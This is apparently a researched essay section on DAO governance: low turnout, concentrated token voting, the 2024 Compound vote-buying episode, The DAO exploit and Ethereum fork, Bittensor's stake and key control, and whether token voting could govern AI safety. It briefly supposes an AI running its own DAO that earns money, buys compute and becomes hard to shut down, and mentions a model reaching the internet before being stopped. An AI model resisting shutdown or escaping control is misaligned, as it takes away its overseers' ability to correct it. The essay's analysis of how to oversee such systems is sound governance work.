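Madhwal and colleagues also found that votes on recent proposals in the median DAO represented about 4.3 per cent of all tokens. The share of eligible voters who take part can be even lower. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of DAO research, cites a fall to between 1 and 2 per cent.

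These figures show who could control a vote, but not whether anyone abuses that power. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) compared the largest delegates, who together held at least 90 per cent of the votes, with everyone else. The two groups disagreed on only six of 84 proposals at Compound, a lending network, and on one proposal at Uniswap, an exchange.

When small holders rarely disagree with large ones, it could mean that the large holders serve them well or that the small holders copy them. One DAO member interviewed for *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) said that many people don't read proposals and follow the largest holders. Another had avoided voting against a proposal for fear of losing reputation.

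Some of the concentration comes from measures that protect DAOs against attack. In 15 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, voters must stake their tokens, which means locking them up for a time. This discourages anyone from buying tokens, passing a harmful proposal and selling before the price falls, and none of these 15 DAOs had suffered such an attack. But many holders don't want to lock up their money for as long as four years, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which stakes them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. Two such intermediaries, Convex and Aura, had 53 per cent of the votes in the Curve network and 65 per cent in Balancer, respectively.

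Exchanges create a similar problem because they hold tokens for their customers. Binance, the largest, held enough of the Lido network's tokens to guarantee the result of any vote, according to Pahari and colleagues. Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, but public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

### Buying a vote

In July 2024, a group of investors took advantage of low turnout at Compound. Over four months, 29 accounts had bought large numbers of tokens, and the group borrowed more. Forum members suspected the group had about 325,000 tokens, but it had over 680,000.

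The group's first two proposals failed, and Pahari and colleagues think other members expected the third to fail too. The third proposal would have moved Compound tokens worth about $24 million into an investment product the group had designed. The group cast 82 per cent of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes, when few opponents had time to respond, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Holders voted with about 13 per cent of all tokens, and less than 7 per cent were enough to win. After negotiations, the group gave up the plan.

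Simple changes to the rules could have prevented this. Three of the DAOs in the study extend a vote by two days if it reaches quorum late, and Lido accepts only "no" votes on the last day of voting. Compound instead appointed someone who could veto proposals.

A veto can work well. Pahari and colleagues examined 28 known attacks on DAOs, of which ten involved buying or borrowing tokens to gain votes. Five of the ten failed, each because a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, another lending network, a proposal to take control of the treasury won a majority of votes, but the veto holder cancelled it. The veto holder has to pay attention, though, and the one at Yuan Finance let a malicious proposal through.

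We cannot tell from the 28 cases how often people buy votes, since some buyers may go unnoticed. A broader clue comes from Kitzler and colleagues, who found that majority ownership of the voting tokens shifted in the days before 14.8 per cent of 8,116 votes. Some of these buyers may have bought tokens simply because they cared about the proposal, but the number of shifts rose sharply just before voting began.

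People can also buy votes without buying tokens. In an election with a secret ballot, a briber can't check how anyone voted. Most DAO votes are public, so a smart contract can confirm a vote and then pay the voter. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) describes open markets for such deals, including Votium. Keeping votes secret makes bribery harder, but only one of the 48 DAOs hid votes during voting, and it published them afterwards.

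### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The best-known case of people overriding a blockchain's rules began with an investment fund called The DAO. In 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Investors would vote on which projects to fund, and the fund's terms made its code the final authority.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a mistake in the code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million:

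1. The attacker's program asked to withdraw its share of the fund.
2. The DAO's contract sent the ether before updating its record of what the attacker was owed.
3. The arrival of the ether caused the attacker's program to ask again, and the contract paid again because its record still showed the full amount.

The program repeated the request many times. The code also prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, so Ethereum's users had time to argue about what to do.

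Ethereum's developers proposed new software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by ether, about 87 per cent supported the change, but holders of only about 5.5 per cent of all ether took part. Most of the people running Ethereum installed the new software on 20 July. Others kept running the old version, in which the attacker still had the ether, and that version became a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic.

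Supporters of the fork believed they had shown that a community can correct an obvious theft. They argued that the investors had agreed to a fund and nobody had meant to accept a programming error. Opponents thought the fork broke the promise that made a blockchain worth using. If developers and large holders could reverse one transaction, they could reverse others under political pressure, and a victim with less influence might get no help.

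Both sides were partly right. The fork returned the money and did not lead to routine reversals on Ethereum. But it also showed that a rule written in code lasts only as long as enough people agree to run that code. The same is true of any limit in an AI network's constitution.

A fork would be a much weaker remedy for a dangerous AI. Investors got their money back because most people treated the new record as the real one, which left the attacker with a less valuable currency. A copy of an AI works equally well whether or not anyone else treats it as the real one. Members who disagreed with a repair could keep running the unrepaired version, as Ethereum Classic's users kept the old blockchain. If an AI was already doing harm, members would also lack the waiting period that gave Ethereum's users time to act.

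### Stake and keys at Bittensor

Two main groups hold power on Bittensor, the network on which strangers trained Covenant-72B. People with a lot of stake influence who gets paid, and the holders of three keys can change the rules.

The network consists of projects called subnets, each of which pays for one kind of AI work. There were 128 in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). The people who do the work get 41 per cent of the new tokens each subnet receives, the validators who score that work get another 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner gets 18 per cent.

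Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, which includes tokens other people have lent them. Suppose three validators with stakes of 60, 25 and 15 score a participant's work at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The network finds the stake-weighted median by adding up stake from the lowest score until it reaches half of the total. Here the median is 0.2, because the first validator has more than half of the stake, so the network cuts the other two scores to 0.2. This prevents a group with little stake from overpaying its friends, but it also lets one validator with most of the stake keep good work from earning its full pay.

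In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured stake in all 64 subnets active up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 per cent of accounts held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1 per cent of accounts held a majority. The pay of the people doing the work was more closely related to their stake than to validators' ratings of them.

The 90 per cent figure exaggerates the inequality, because it includes workers, who don't need a large stake to do their job. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent still held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. Lui and Sun also found that older and larger subnets tended to be less concentrated, so the problem may ease with time. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards between subnets. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

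Even an equal distribution of stake would not have given participants control of the rules. In late 2024, Bittensor promised in its documentation to move from control by its foundation to "community ownership over time". Three foundation employees would propose changes, and a majority of a Senate, made up of the validators with the most stake, would have to approve them. By 2026 the developers had removed that voting system but kept the foundation employees' three keys.

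Under the plan Bittensor's developers proposed in June 2026, a selected group of 20 community members would propose changes, and a group of three would vote on them before a wider review. Anyone else with an idea would have to persuade one of the 20 to propose it, so whoever selected the 20 would have considerable control over the agenda. According to Bittensor's documentation, the review would add no check on the three until people filled the seats on the reviewing bodies.

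Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, partly over a dispute about these powers. The crypto news site Unchained reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of resisting any real transfer of authority, making changes on his own and selling tokens to pressure the company financially. Steeves described his token sales as ordinary, and the charge about control remains unproven. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the network, reports that Dare sold all his tokens within hours of leaving and raises the question of whether he was a whistleblower or had cheated other holders. The token's price fell by 15 per cent before partly recovering, according to The Block.

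Replacing the keys with a simple token vote would create a different danger, because someone could buy enough votes to control the network. Bittensor's tokens were worth about $3.4 billion in March 2026. At that price, the 5 per cent of tokens needed to win a vote with 10 per cent turnout would cost about $170 million. Buying that many would push the price up, but the total might still be less than the cost of building a leading AI.

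### Should a DAO run an AI company?

Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, argue that DAOs could make the ethical decisions of AI developers binding. Their main example is a 2018 petition by about 4,000 Google employees, which led the company to give up a military contract. Managers could reverse that decision at any time because the employees had no vote. In a DAO, members could decide which AI projects to fund, set the terms of service and choose who may use the AI. A public record of changes to the model would also help auditors.

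The example supports giving employees a vote more than it supports a DAO. If votes were allocated by token holdings, investors who wanted the contract might have outvoted the employees. A DAO's members could also reverse an earlier vote, just as Google's managers could change their minds. Clifton and colleagues worked for Algovera, an organisation that already used blockchain voting to fund AI projects. They acknowledged that attackers could buy control, that voters might be poorly informed, and that an AI with its own DAO could earn money, buy computing power and become difficult to shut down. They also cited an informal survey of 422 DAO participants in which 79 per cent were men between 20 and 40, a far less diverse electorate than their argument requires.

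In their survey of AI and blockchains, Allen and colleagues take a narrower view of what a community could usefully control.

| Decision | Suited to community control? |
|---|---|
| Which values the model should follow | Yes, because this depends on values more than technical skill |
| Data for pre-training | Hardly, because there is too much to review |
| Data for later training | Yes, because the choices affect behaviour and bias |
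| Number of layers and similar design choices | No, because these are technical |
| Safety tests and the standard for release | Partly, because these combine values with technical judgement |

A network could enforce its members' decisions about training by requiring developers to deposit money, which they would lose if they failed to prove that they had followed those decisions. Nobody can yet produce such proof for a leading model. Allen and colleagues report that the AI networks already exploring DAOs let members decide technical settings of the network, but not how the models should behave.

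Release standards matter most for safety. Members could set an acceptable level of risk, as a citizens' assembly might, and leave specialists to judge whether a model met it. However, large token holders could dominate the choice of specialists.

### Could voters judge safety in time?

DAO votes take days by design. With one day's notice, three days of voting and a two-day wait before the change takes effect, members would need six days to act. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September 2026 ran for less than three hours before someone stopped it. Shortening the vote would help in an emergency, but it would also help groups like the one at Compound, which relied on opponents having no time to respond.

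Many DAOs therefore have a small council that can pause the system immediately. Madhwal and colleagues point out that this creates a second centre of power, and that much depends on how long a pause can last and whether members can replace the council. An AI network could let its council stop the AI for a few days but require a full vote to change the AI's goals or safeguards. The council then could not use an emergency to take over, although it could still fail to act.

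Networks that vote may find it harder to judge well than to act quickly. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes are related to the order of the options and to which option the proposal's author chose. This pattern gives little reason to expect careful, independent judgement, although the link with authors' choices may exist because authors prefer popular options. Under Condorcet's theorem, larger groups are more likely to be right only if their members judge at least partly independently, so 1,000 people who copy one delegate are no more likely to be right than that delegate alone.

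Some safety decisions also involve dangerous information, such as a new way to make an AI much more capable. Clifton and colleagues warn that each voter who receives it could leak it. If each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 1 per cent with a committee of ten and 63 per cent with 1,000 voters.

Token holders also have a financial interest in the outcome of a vote. A six-month pause might lower the token's price, and a holder who planned to sell soon would have good reason to vote against it. Staking makes voters keep their tokens for longer, but like a company's shareholders, they would still bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

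### Capture of networks, companies and states

Companies and states can fall under the control of a small group too, but the group usually has to do it in different ways.

| | Token-voting network | Listed company | Democratic state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Token holders, mostly anonymous | Shareholders | Adult citizens, with one vote each |
| Can someone buy control? | Yes, often secretly | Yes, but large buyers must usually identify themselves | Not openly, because buying votes is a crime |
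| Who can correct an abuse? | A veto holder, or users who fork the network | Courts and regulators | Courts and voters at the next election |
| How can a dissenter leave? | Sell the tokens or join a fork | Sell the shares | Emigrate |

Voting power can be concentrated in companies too. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta through special shares. But the public knows this, and shareholders can sue directors who break their legal duties. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it. The group at Compound held nearly 7 per cent of the tokens across many anonymous accounts, and the other members underestimated its holdings by half.

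Companies also can't vote with shares they hold themselves, but Pahari and colleagues found treasury tokens registered to vote in one DAO, and tokens that people had not yet earned registered in five. Whoever controls such tokens can outvote members who paid for theirs.

States have much higher turnout than DAOs and give poor citizens the same vote as rich ones. Nearly two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. But a group that captures a state gains an army and a police force, and its citizens may be unable to leave. Someone who captures an ordinary DAO usually gets only its money and software. A network that ran the world's most capable AI would be far more valuable to capture, and selling its token would not protect anyone from the AI's actions.

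A network can adopt some protections from companies and states. SuperRare, a DAO for digital art, elects the people who carry out its decisions and requires candidates to prove their identity, so that a court could punish a dishonest one. An AI network could do the same for its emergency council and key holders. The network would then depend partly on the courts in the countries where those people lived, and governments there could pressure them.
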